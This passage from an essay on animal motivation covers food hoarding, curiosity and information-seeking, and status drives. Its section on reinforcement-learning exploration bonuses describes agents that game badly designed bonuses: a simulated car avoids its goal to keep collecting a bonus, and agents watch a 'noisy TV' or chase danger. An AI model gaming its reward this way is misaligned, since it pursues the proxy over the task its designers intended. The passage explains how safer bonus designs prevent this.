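O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that hoarding is compulsive and automatic. They propose that the motivation to hoard is always high and competes with the motivation to eat, so a bird starts eating a nut and hides the rest once its appetite drops. If they are right, birds hoard less in midwinter because they are hungry enough to eat whatever they find, and a bird with unlimited food in late winter should start hoarding intensely again. Nobody has yet tested that prediction properly.

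The abstract of their paper describes the decision to hoard as independent of the food's value, which is too strong given the second study. The bitter nuts also probably had some use. The birds ate some of them completely after retrieving them, and O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that bad food may be better than none later. The results fit a strong urge to hide whatever is in the beak, but a bird that plans ahead and accepts poor food might do much the same.

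### Hunger and hoarding

If hoarding has its own drive, it should be possible to change hoarding without changing eating. Hamsters are useful for testing this because they respond to a fast differently from rats and mice, which mostly eat more afterwards. Siberian hamsters eat little or no more than usual after a fast but hoard much more, according to Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider's (2013) review, *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*. In Syrian hamsters, hoarding increases ten- to a hundredfold, as Schneider, Benton and colleagues (2017) report in *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*.

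Partial food restriction also produces the effect. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment in which female hamsters received 75 percent of their normal food for up to 12 days. On each test evening, tunnels connected their home cage to food in one direction and a male in the other for 90 minutes. The hamsters hoarded more the longer the restriction had lasted, but the amount they ate in those 90 minutes did not change significantly. Hoarding fell once they had unlimited food.

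Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, found something similar in Brandt's voles, which live on the grasslands of Inner Mongolia and store food in autumn. After 48 hours without food, voles in ordinary cages ate 33 percent more than controls during the first two hours. Other voles could carry pellets to their home cage through a 90-centimetre tube. After the same fast, they hoarded 140 percent more than controls but ate no more. Each group had only seven voles, but the comparison suggests that these animals will store extra food instead of eating it if they can.

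These results don't rule out planning, because hunger is a sign that food is scarce, which is when a planner should store more. Stronger evidence for a separate mechanism comes from the brain. Neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that stimulates appetite, makes Siberian hamsters eat by acting on one type of receptor and hoard by acting on another, as Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues describe. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, a brain area long regarded as the centre of appetite control, reduces the extra eating that neuropeptide Y causes but not the extra hoarding. When researchers injected neuropeptide Y together with a related messenger, eating rose within an hour, but hoarding didn't rise until 4 to 14 hours after the injection, by which time two more brain areas had become active.

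In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, injecting another messenger, RFRP-3, slightly increased hoarding in hamsters that had unlimited food. These hamsters had no shortage to plan for, though the injection may have made them feel as if they did.

Eating and hoarding are only partly separate, because many of the same signals influence both. Ghrelin, a stomach hormone that rises during a fast, makes Siberian hamsters eat slightly more for a short time and hoard far more, lastingly. Leptin, a hormone from body fat, reduces the hoarding that follows a fast. O'Hagan and colleagues review similar findings in birds. Moderately raised corticosterone, a stress hormone, made mountain chickadees eat and hoard more, while injections of ghrelin and leptin made coal tits do less of both. Ghrelin had no effect on hoarding in a later study of black-capped chickadees. Hunger and hoarding therefore often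 rise together over days or months, even though an animal must either eat or store each piece of food.

That conflict over the single nut may explain why Jacobs had to feed her squirrels before they would cache, whereas hamsters hoard more after a fast. A hungry squirrel with one nut eats it, but a hamster can carry food home in its cheek pouches before choosing whether to eat or store it.

The clearest trigger apart from hunger is day length. Black-capped chickadees hoard more when the days get shorter, regardless of the state of their sex organs, so sex hormones are an unlikely cause. The birds might be responding to having less time to feed, but O'Hagan and colleagues call the evidence for that ambiguous. Days shorten well before the worst of winter, so a bird that responds to the change would start storing food in time without knowing why.

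### Do jays store for tomorrow?

The case for foresight rests mainly on western scrub-jays, which hide nuts, seeds and insects all year round, though early work on them seemed to count against it. Clayton and Dickinson (1999), in *Motivational control of caching behaviour in the scrub jay, Aphelocoma coerulescens*, let jays eat or hide one kind of item and then offered them items to hide. Both eating and hiding reduced later hiding, even of stones, and the reduction was greatest when the items were the same both times. The last experiment used powdered food, which a jay can eat but can't hide. After eating it, the birds hid less, but only of the food they had just eaten.

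Clayton and Dickinson infer that both the feeding system and an independent caching system control hoarding. The result with powdered food counts against a completely separate urge, since a jay that is tired of eating peanuts also hides fewer of them. It also counts against foresight, because a jay's being full of peanuts this morning is a poor guide to whether it will want them next week.

Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, summarise an experiment that Correia, Dickinson and Clayton published in 2007, in which jays' present and future appetites favoured different foods. Suppose a jay is full of peanuts when it hides food, and will be full of kibble, a dry dog food, when it recovers its caches. Its present appetite favours hiding kibble, but it will want peanuts later. On the first trial the jays followed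 their present appetite. On the second and third they switched to the food they would want at recovery.

The change between trials means the birds could have learned what to do. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes an explanation called mnemonic association. Under this explanation, when a jay digs up a peanut that it badly wants, it remembers hiding it, and the reward strengthens the act of hiding peanuts. The memory links the reward to the hiding despite the delay, so the jay doesn't need to imagine a future meal.

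That explanation can't account for an experiment that Raby and colleagues also published in 2007. For six days, eight jays spent their mornings alternately in a room that always had breakfast and a room that never did, as Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports. The researchers shut them in for two hours at a time and ground up the food so that they couldn't store it, according to Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*. Then, one evening, the jays got whole pine nuts and access to both rooms, and they hid most of the nuts in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered kibble, and the jays tended to hide in each room the food that it usually lacked. They had only one chance to hide food in each experiment, so they couldn't have learned where to put it from recovering food earlier.

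But the birds could have been following a simpler rule, to hide each food where there has been little of it. A bird with this rule would pass Raby and colleagues' test without thinking about breakfast. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested this explanation, and Amodio and colleagues call the behaviour compensatory caching. Spreading food out protects it from a thief that raids one place or one kind of food. American crows, for example, carry walnuts up to 2 kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

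Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment to tell the two apart, using Eurasian jays. For nine days each bird visited three rooms in turn, while food was present every other day. Birds that started with food had this experience:

| Room | First, second and third visits | Visits with food | What the pattern predicts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | food, none, food | 2 of 3 | none, on day 10 |
| B | none, food, none | 1 of 3 | food, on day 11 |
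| C | food, none, food | 2 of 3 | none, on day 12 |

A jay that planned ahead should put its nuts in room A, or in A and C, while one that compensated for past shortages should choose B.

The three jays that started with food fitted neither compensatory caching nor planning, and spread their nuts almost evenly across the three rooms. One hid 7, 8 and 7, and another hid 9, 8 and 8. The other three jays started without food, which reversed the predictions. Their choices roughly fitted compensatory caching, though one of them hid only two nuts. In a statistical comparison of all six birds, the model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version of the experiment with two foods also supported neither idea, although one of its six birds hid nothing and another hid a single item.

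This task was harder than Raby and colleagues', so it was not a replication. The visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, and the food in each room kept changing. Amodio and colleagues also tested each bird only once, so they can rule out only very large effects. Still, the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* notes that Canada jays did not store food for the next morning as scrub-jays had, and that some attempts to repeat the planning results have failed.

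Brea and colleagues simulated birds to address the dispute. In their main model, a bird has several kinds of hunger, a memory of what it hid and when, and a tendency to hide each food in each place. Two rules change that tendency. The tendency to hide a food in a place slowly grows while the bird is there and hungry for that food. It also rises or falls depending on whether the bird later finds its cache in good condition, spoiled or missing. The first rule reproduces the breakfast result without the simulated bird ever representing the next morning, because a jay that is hungry in a bare room becomes more inclined to hide food there.

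Brea and colleagues compared this model with the results of 28 experiments, 11 of them about planning. When they simulated ten times as many birds as the real experiments used, the model reproduced 85 to 90 percent of the most important statistical results. A rival model that planned explicitly, by replaying its past experiences, did no better. A version whose tendency to hide food could not change did worse on the planning experiments, so the jays must be learning something. The researchers had to fit the model to each experiment separately, because one set of parameters couldn't account for how much the results differed between experiments. This much freedom makes a good fit less impressive, but the model still shows that the published results can be explained without foresight.

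If jays look ahead, the way they hide food should depend on when they will get it back. Thom and Clayton gave eight jays 40 mealworms each (one bird got 30 wax worms) and three trays to hide them in, then returned one tray after 1 hour, another after 25 and the last after 49. Mealworms spoil quickly, and the longer they are left, the more time thieves have to find them, so jays that look ahead should favour the tray that comes back first. But the birds used the first and last trays about equally. In a second experiment, the jays hid about five worms whether the delay was 7 minutes or 26 hours. The birds may never have worked out when each tray would come back, so the results are only weak evidence against foresight.

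The best remaining evidence for foresight concerns theft. Clayton and colleagues describe jays that hid about 80 percent of their food in the shade when another jay was watching, but had no such preference in private. Later, when they were alone, they moved the food they had stored in plain view. Only jays that had themselves stolen food did much of this, and the experimenters never let them recover what they had moved, so finding it safe could not have rewarded them. These birds may well anticipate thieves, but a jay could have foresight about how to protect a store and still start storing because of a built-in urge.

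### Hoarding and the three tests

The voles provide better evidence that hoarding appears early than the clumsy first attempts of young ravens do. Zhang and colleagues' voles came from a laboratory colony and had always had unlimited food. Yet before any fast, 14 of the 20 that spent four weeks in the cages with a tube hoarded. They can't have learned the value of a store by going hungry, though they might have learned that having pellets near the nest is pleasant. The other six hoarded little or nothing, so the urge varies a good deal between voles.

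Persistence is harder to judge because the answer depends on what is supposed to persist. Clayton and colleagues repeatedly let jays hide peanuts and wax worms, their favourite food. When the experimenters stole all the worms before the birds returned, the jays almost stopped hiding them within five trials. When the experimenters replaced the worms with spoiled ones, the jays learned even faster. In both cases they hid more peanuts instead. The value the jays placed on hiding worms was evidently learned, and it faded as a learned value should, but their inclination to hide something persisted.

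We would expect this division if selection had fixed a broad urge to store and left the details to learning. Such an urge also fits the jays' habit of hiding stones, which they cannot eat, when they have no suitable food. Clayton and colleagues take this habit as a sign of an innate, compulsive motivation. Rats seem to learn even less from losses. In an experiment they cite, rats kept storing food in places where it was always stolen or spoiled, even though they returned after only 45 minutes. This is some of the most direct evidence that storing persists despite losses, and it raises the same question as game-playing AI agents that collect more keys than they can use.

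Day length triggers hoarding in chickadees, and hoarding in hamsters has partly separate brain mechanisms. Both findings suggest that hoarding has a drive of its own. But hunger also triggers hoarding in many species, so the drive is better described as working alongside appetite than as fully independent of it. In jays, at least, hoarding is also more than a reflex, because they change what they hide and where according to their experience and the other birds around them. None of these experiments required an animal to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, for the chance to store food.

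The most likely explanation for most hoarding is therefore a built-in urge that learning steers toward particular foods and places. Foresight may add something in scrub-jays, but the evidence that it makes them store food is weak. The most helpful experiment would remove every cache of every food for months while keeping fresh food plentiful, unlike the worm experiments, in which the peanuts were always still there. Thom and Clayton say that jays keep caching without any feedback at recovery, but a learned value would also last if nothing contradicted it.

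## Exploration: why animals seek information that brings no reward

Experimenters can make information useless by providing it when an animal can no longer act on it, which is easier than making a food store useless by repeatedly robbing it. Many animals still seek the useless information, sometimes giving up a lot of food to get it. They may have a built-in drive for information, or they may have learned to like it because it often leads to something good.

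### Exploring without a bodily need

Hull's theory that all motivation comes from bodily needs dominated the field in the late 1930s and the 1940s, according to the online textbook page *competence motivation*. It implied that a fed, watered and safe animal would explore only if exploring had previously helped it satisfy a need. Robert Woodworth, who borrowed the word "drive" from mechanics, had taken a different view in 1918, counting exploration as part of our "native equipment" (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019).

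Experiments on rats gave Hull's critics plenty of evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Stimulation Drives* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an area they can explore. They will also learn to turn a wheel to get into another compartment that contains no food or mate, and learn to tell brightnesses apart when the only reward for a correct response is 60 seconds in a maze. Learning an arbitrary action such as turning a wheel meets Teitelbaum's criterion for motivation.

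Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without any reward. In *To know or not to know?*, a review of animal curiosity, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note that monkeys keep solving such puzzles over many days. This is hard to explain with Hull's theory, but the monkeys aren't clearly seeking information either, since a monkey that reopens a familiar latch can't be learning much. In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed a motive that fits the puzzles better. He called it effectance motivation, roughly a desire to have an effect on one's surroundings.

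Daniel Berlyne drew together much of the work on curiosity in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*. He thought that curiosity was a motive to reduce uncertainty and that gaining information could be rewarding in itself, as eating is.

Exploration depends partly on bodily needs. Underfed animals spend more time exploring mazes and new objects, according to *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, which makes sense if they need to find new food. But hunger can strengthen exploration without being its source, just as it strengthens hoarding in hamsters.

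### Paying for useless news

In the rat experiments, the new compartment might have contained something useful. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes an experiment that ruled this out. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. One colour led to a shape that showed whether a big or a small drink of water was coming, and the other led to a shape that gave no information about the drink. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkeys chose.

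Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 percent of the time and the other nearly always, although this didn't bring them any extra water. Knowing in advance might still have let them enjoy the water more by preparing for it, for example by tensing their cheeks. So the researchers ran a second version in which an informative shape always appeared well before the drink, and the monkeys could choose only whether to find out immediately or a little later. They preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice of colour too.

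The researchers also recorded from 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire when things turn out better than expected. These neurons responded to the promise of information much as they did to the promise of a big drink. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference, but a comparison between only two monkeys is weak evidence of a link.

Some birds give up much of their food for this kind of information. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings a choice between two options that each took ten seconds. One gave food half the time, with no signal beforehand of whether food was coming. The other gave food only 20 percent of the time, but a signal showed at once whether food was coming. The starlings chose the informative option on 99.9 percent of trials. They still preferred it when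 the researchers lowered its chance of food to 10 percent, which meant losing 80 percent of the food they could have had. At 5 percent they chose it about three-quarters of the time, but they varied so much that this wasn't statistically different from indifference. When it never gave food, they stopped choosing it.

The birds had learned what the signals meant. When they could choose directly between signals, they chose the one for certain food over an uncertain one more than 80 percent of the time, and they rarely chose the one for no food.

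Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the same preference would make sense in the wild, because a predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds. If the predator catches one kind of prey 20 percent of the time and abandons the hopeless chases at once, ten chases produce two meals in 20 seconds. If it catches another kind 50 percent of the time but gets no warning of failure, ten chases produce five meals in 100 seconds. The prey that gives warning provides food twice as fast. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait the full ten seconds even when it knows no food is coming, so the same preference gets it less food.

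This explanation works only if we ignore the time spent searching between chases. With ten-second chases, the 50 percent prey becomes the better choice once the average search takes more than about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume, for theoretical reasons, that birds ignore search time when they compare two options. But if birds do ignore it, the preference could also leave them with less food in the wild when prey is hard to find.

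### What is it worth to try something new?

An animal might not need a drive for information if it could work out what the information was worth, but working that out takes some calculation even in a very simple case.

Suppose a bird can visit a familiar bush that always yields a reward of s, or a new bush that yields either 1 or nothing on each visit. The new bush's chance of yielding 1 is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the bird has only one visit left, the new bush yields 1/2 on average, so the bird should try it if s is below 1/2.

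With two visits left, trying the new bush also helps the bird to choose its second visit. If the bush pays, the chance that it will pay again rises to 2/3. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 1/3 and the bird can go back to the familiar bush. For values of s between 1/3 and 2/3, the total is

value of trying the new bush first = 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × s) = 5/6 + s/2

Staying with the familiar bush is worth 2s, which equals the value of trying the new bush when s is 5/9. If s is 0.52, the bird should try the new bush, even though its next meal will be smaller on average. The same reasoning gives the thresholds for three and four visits.

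| Visits left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the new bush if s is below | 1/2 | 5/9 | 13/22 | 77/125 |
| Threshold minus 1/2 | 0 | 1/18 | 1/11 | 0.116 |

The bottom row shows how strong a liking for new bushes must be to replace the planner's calculation. A short-sighted bird considers only its next meal, but with a bonus of 1/18 for trying a new bush, it makes the same first choice as a planner with two visits left. To match a planner with three visits left, it needs a bonus of 1/11. The planner's threshold keeps rising toward 1 as the number of visits grows, because a bird that finds a good bush can return to it more times.

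A bird with the wrong exploration bonus gets less food. If a familiar bush yields 0.55, a bird with a bonus of 1/11 would try the new bush even on its last visit, and get 0.05 less on average than if it had stayed with the familiar one. A bird with no bonus and three visits left would stay with the familiar bush, and get 0.075 less in total than a bird that plans ahead. The bonus should also shrink as the bird gets to know the new bush. With two visits left, it should be 1/18 if the bush is untried, 1/24 after one failure and 1/30 after one success.

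The calculation grows quickly with the number of unknown bushes, because a planner has to consider every possible record of successes and failures. With up to ten visits, there are 66 possible records for one unknown bush, 1,001 for two, 184,756 for five and about 30 million for ten. Real foraging is harder still, since food regrows and the animal's choices determine where it is next. John Gittins showed that there is a simpler way to choose optimally if the options are independent and later rewards count for less by a constant factor. The agent scores each option separately, adding a bonus for what it might learn to the option's average payoff, and chooses the highest score.

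A bird can't count its remaining visits, and Samuelson and Swinkels expect a want to make up for this kind of gap in an animal's judgement. The bird's ancestors typically lived for a certain time in a certain kind of place, and selection could have adjusted the strength of their curiosity to suit. The arithmetic shows that such a curiosity bonus would be useful, but it can't show that animals have one.

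### Exploration bonuses and the noisy TV

Programmers who use reinforcement learning have the same problem. When reward is rare, a program may never find any by chance, so they often add a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses can also help a simulated forager that hunts worms, and researchers have tried them on language models.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) explains what these bonuses do. It describes an agent's situation by where the agent is and everything it has experienced. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that it can safely eat. A nearby bush has a 10 percent chance of being better, but the caterpillar must use energy to find out. To decide well, it has to account for what it would learn at the bush, since it can stay if the bush is better and return if it isn't.

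One way to analyze exploration is to split the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its present position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much more it can expect because of what it has learned. Most learning programs don't account for the value of information. An exploration bonus acts as a rough estimate of it, and helps as long as the estimate is good.

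The best-known bad estimate of information's value is the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose a program earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. This works well in a maze, because new rooms are more surprising than familiar ones. But if one room has a television that changes channels at random, the program may stop there and watch. It never gets better at predicting the next channel, so it keeps earning the bonus even though the information has no value. If the bonus is instead for accurate predictions, the program can end up looking at a blank wall.

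Lidayan and colleagues prove that a certain form of bonus avoids lasting harm. The programmer gives a score to everything the agent has experienced so far, and pays the agent for changes in that score. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the rule is

bonus = score now − score one step ago

When these bonuses are added up, the scores between the first and last cancel out, so the discounted total over an endless life is the same whatever the agent does. The bonus therefore can't change which way of learning is best, although it can help a program search for it. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that any other form of bonus will mislead the search in some environment.

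For an ordinary agent, which settles on one policy for a task, the score must also never fall and must have an upper limit. Under these conditions, after enough training, the policy that earns the most with the bonus is arbitrarily close to the policy that earns the most without it.

In one test, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the score was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers early on and still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. When it instead received a bonus for varying its last ten pulls, it kept leaving the rewarded lever to pull others.

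Another test used a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley to a flag. An agent that earned a bonus for being far from the bottom learned to avoid the flag so it could keep collecting the bonus. An agent that earned a bonus for exceeding its greatest distance so far reached the flag sooner than an agent with no bonus. The same idea would solve the noisy TV problem. A program that earns a bonus for improving its best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples gains nothing by watching random channels.

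The guarantee for ordinary agents applies only eventually, and an agent could waste a lot of time before then. Making a bonus safe can also make it less useful. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier methods for making bonuses safe on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are very rare. An ordinary novelty bonus makes agents seek out danger in this game, which is known as "dancing with skulls". None of the three safe versions did better than the ordinary bonus. The paper's new method did better by adjusting the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise change which action was best. But the agent has to estimate which action is best, so in practice the method depends on how accurate those estimates are.

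Animals may have some protection against noisy televisions. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded touchscreen game with buttons that made a puppet appear with more or less visual noise. The macaques somewhat favored the button that produced an intermediate amount. Ajuwon and colleagues' review also describes infants who looked longest at the sequences from which they were learning fastest. Either preference would steer an animal away from pure noise.

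An animal staring at a screen will eventually get hungry, which should also help it stop. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) proposes testing whether limited energy would have the same effect on artificial agents.

### Is curiosity learned?

Information usually leads to reward, so an animal might learn to like information itself, as people learn to like money. This general liking should fade when the information stops being useful. But an animal could also learn to prefer useless information in another way, and that preference would not fade.

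The informative colour sometimes led to a shape that was always followed by a big drink, so the monkeys had good reason to keep liking that shape. They may have chosen the colour to see the shape, without caring about information at all. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

Ordinary learned values don't quite explain the choice. Suppose the shape for a big drink is worth 1 to a monkey and the shape for a small drink is worth 0. The informative colour leads to each of them half the time, so it is worth 1/2. The meaningless shapes are also worth 1/2, since either drink may follow, so the monkey should be indifferent. Learned values can explain the choice only if good news counts for more than bad news. For example, if the shape for a small drink were worth 0.2, the informative colour would be worth 0.6. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*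 gives a similar account, in which animals enjoy looking forward to a reward they know is coming.

The evidence differs between species. Ajuwon and colleagues report in a review that pigeons don't seem interested in signals that identify only bad outcomes, as we would expect if they want only good news. But rats prefer the informative option even when no obvious signal announces the food, which suggests that they want more than good news. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say their results can't settle whether monkeys do too.

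Better evidence comes from an experiment in which looking could not bring good news about a reward. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, showed monkeys familiar patterns on a screen. Looking at some of them made a pattern the monkey had never seen before appear, while looking at others made another familiar pattern appear. Either way, the monkey got the same juice at the same time. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to something new. They had already been trained extensively, and one then took part in 123 recording sessions, so if they had merely learned that new things lead to juice, their preference should have faded.

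Brain recordings also suggest that monkeys have a partly separate mechanism for seeking new things, while the dopamine system handles news about rewards. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, became active before a monkey looked at a pattern that would lead to something new. When the researchers inactivated the region, the monkeys sought novelty less. Most of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to unexpected juice but not to novelty. If the monkeys had valued novelty as a sign of juice, these neurons should have responded to novelty too.

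Stimulating certain brain cells can make mice explore when exploring is of no use to them. Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, trained hungry mice to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze until they chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers activated one type of cell in the median raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, the mice entered the empty arm more often. In another task, activating these cells made thirsty mice leave the routine that earned them water and investigate holes in the wall that did nothing. But suppressing the cells did not reduce exploration, so other parts of the brain must also be able to produce it.

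Learning can also produce good exploration without a bonus if it runs over enough lifetimes. Lidayan and colleagues trained a network to play a game with two levers, one of which gave a reward 10 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. Each game lasted ten pulls and began with no indication of which lever was better. At first the network switched levers too often, but training on the reward alone reduced this over many games. An animal can't repeat its life the way the network repeated the game, so this training is more like selection across generations than like one animal's learning.

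If ordinary learning were enough to create a preference for advance information, most animals that learn should have one. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, gave eight goldfish a version of the starlings' choice in which both options were rewarded half the time, so choosing information did not reduce the reward. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days. The fish learned to tell the signals apart but never came to prefer the informative option. The simple version of learned value predicts this result. It counts against the idea that ordinary learning produces the preference in every species, though goldfish may just weigh good and bad news more evenly than pigeons do.

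A stronger test would be whether curiosity is greatest where information is most useful. An animal whose food changes often should gain more from exploring than one whose food is always the same, if what it learns stays true long enough to use. The comparison with goldfish can't test this, because fish differ from birds and mammals in too many other ways. Mammals also seem less willing than birds to give up food for information. Rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, stop choosing the informative option when it means losing a lot of food, but it isn't clear that this has anything to do with how they live in the wild.

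Age may be easier to study than habitat. In their review, Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing cuttlefish, which live for only about two years, so researchers could follow their curiosity over a whole lifetime. If curiosity serves to collect knowledge for later, young cuttlefish should want information more than old ones. The bushes example leads to the same prediction, because the right bonus for trying something new shrinks to zero as the last visit approaches.

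## Status: an inborn want or a learned means?

An experimenter can rob a jay's caches or give a starling information it cannot use. Making rank worthless is much harder, because a high-ranking animal nearly always benefits from its position. So when an animal or a person keeps trying to rise, the reason might be a separate drive for rank, or just that rank keeps bringing benefits.

### Dominance and prestige

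The word "status" covers two things that may need different explanations. Dominance is rank that rests on force or threat, as when a hen pecks its flockmates away from the food. Prestige is deference that others give freely, as when hunters follow the advice of the best tracker. Henrich and Gil-White, who set out this distinction in 2001, argued that deferring to high-ranking members of a cooperative group gave our ancestors chances to learn, which helped them survive and reproduce (summarised in Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022). The hunters, for example, give the tracker respect and favours and in return get to watch the tracker work.

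In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, the psychologists Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) use "status" to mean prestige alone. In their example, a supervisor who got his job through nepotism has power without status because his staff do not respect him. Power and status often go together, though. Groups tend to prefer large men as leaders, for example, so a man's size can make others both fear and respect him.

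### What rank brings

The best summary of what status does for human reproduction is by the anthropologists von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*. They combined 288 results from 46 studies. Some studies measured status by political influence, and others by things that tend to confer it, such as strength, hunting skill or wealth. The overall effect was 0.19, on a scale that is almost the same as an ordinary correlation when effects are small. It varied with the outcome and with whether men could have several wives:

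| Effect of a man's status on | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Number of births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of his children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "Quality" of his wife, such as her age or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

In nonhuman male primates, the effect of rank on mating success was 0.80, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. Squaring the correlations shows that rank accounts for roughly 44 percent of the variation in mating success among these primates, while status accounts for about 4 percent among men, even in polygynous societies.

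Von Rueden and Jaeggi expected that status might matter less among foragers, who are often egalitarian, than among farmers and herders, but they did not find this. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend gardens and 0.18 for farmers. It was 0.29 for herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results and does not differ significantly from the others. It also made little difference whether the studies measured strength, hunting, wealth or influence. If the same was true of our ancestors, selection may have favoured a broad want for standing over a want for any particular way of getting it.

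However, these results are all correlations, and all concern men. A strong man might have more surviving children because he is healthy rather than because others defer to him.

The economists' models predict a separate drive only if the benefits of rank come mainly through later offspring. Research on the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon suggests that they do. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, high-status men do not receive more food from others than their peers do. Prestigious and dominant men both have more children within marriage. Prestigious men also marry women who start having children earlier, and fewer of their children die, but dominant men lack these two advantages. UC Santa Barbara, where some of this research took place, also stresses the role of allies, who help in conflicts and in producing food. Wealth isn't necessary for status to bring such benefits.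 *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, men whom more campmates chose in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives, and that men with several wives had more living children for their age.

But status can bring a man sex and the help of allies much sooner than it brings him children, and people already want both. If he can see that status leads to them, he doesn't need an inborn want for status, just as Samuelson and Swinkels's animal doesn't need one for courtship. An animal needs a separate drive for something with a late effect on fitness only if it can't learn from an earlier reward that the thing is useful.

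### Watching the neighbours

Some economists think people may care about their relative position because other people's choices are informative. Larry Samuelson proposed such a model in 2004. As Rayo and Robson describe it, what others consume carries information about a hidden feature of the environment. The individual misjudges how reliable his own information is compared with theirs, so Samuelson looks for the best that selection could do despite that mistake.

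Rayo and Robson's own version adds a second individual to their model of inborn wants. Take again the animal fattening for winter, which gains 8.5 kilograms because its lineage's history suggests 10, its own signs suggest 4, and history counts three times as much. A second animal of the same species watches it. This animal's own signs suggest 6 kilograms. It cannot see the first animal's signs, but the first animal's size reflects them. The best estimate from all the information is

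(3 × 10 + 4 + 6) / 5 = 8 kilograms

The second animal will arrive at 8 without knowing any of this history if its utility function is

utility = fitness − 4 × (own gain − neighbour's gain)²

If the neighbour had gained 9.5 kilograms, the second animal would gain 8.8. For each extra kilogram the neighbour gains, the second animal gains another 0.8, which Rayo and Robson call a "keeping up with the Jones's" effect. The more precise the lineage's information, the more closely the second animal should copy. Rayo and Robson connect this with an experiment in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers.

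This better explains wanting to keep up than wanting to be on top. The squared term in the example penalises an animal as heavily for getting a kilogram ahead of its neighbour as for falling a kilogram behind, whereas people competing for status are usually glad to be ahead. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people often prefer to have more of a good, such as salary, than others do. That preference makes more sense if the benefit depends on rank, as when men compete for the same wives.

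### The case for a separate drive

Anderson and colleagues set four conditions for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying it must affect people's long-term wellbeing, and people must pursue it in many ways and settings. It must not derive from another motive, and it must appear in people of different cultures, ages and personalities.

They find a good deal of evidence for all four. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average standardised effect of 0.45. When business students graduated and took jobs, their wellbeing rose and fell with their status. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, people who felt respected reported higher wellbeing in every region. People also react strongly to threats to their status. A review of 208 experiments found that stressful tasks raised the hormone cortisol more than three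 times as much when other people might judge the performance.

The condition about other motives matters most here. Some psychologists think people want status only because they want others to like them. Anderson and colleagues reply that status still predicted wellbeing after researchers accounted for how accepted people felt. People also pass up chances to be liked in order to protect their status. For instance, they avoid asking for help, even though asking tends to make others like them.

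This is strong evidence that a want for status is more than a want to belong, but it doesn't show that the want is inborn. Belonging is the only alternative explanation that Anderson and colleagues examine closely. They don't test whether people want status because it brings food, partners, safety or control. They point out that status would be attractive even if evolutionary explanations were wrong, because people with high status get attention, privileges, influence and scarce goods in every society. A want for status learned from these rewards would therefore also be universal.

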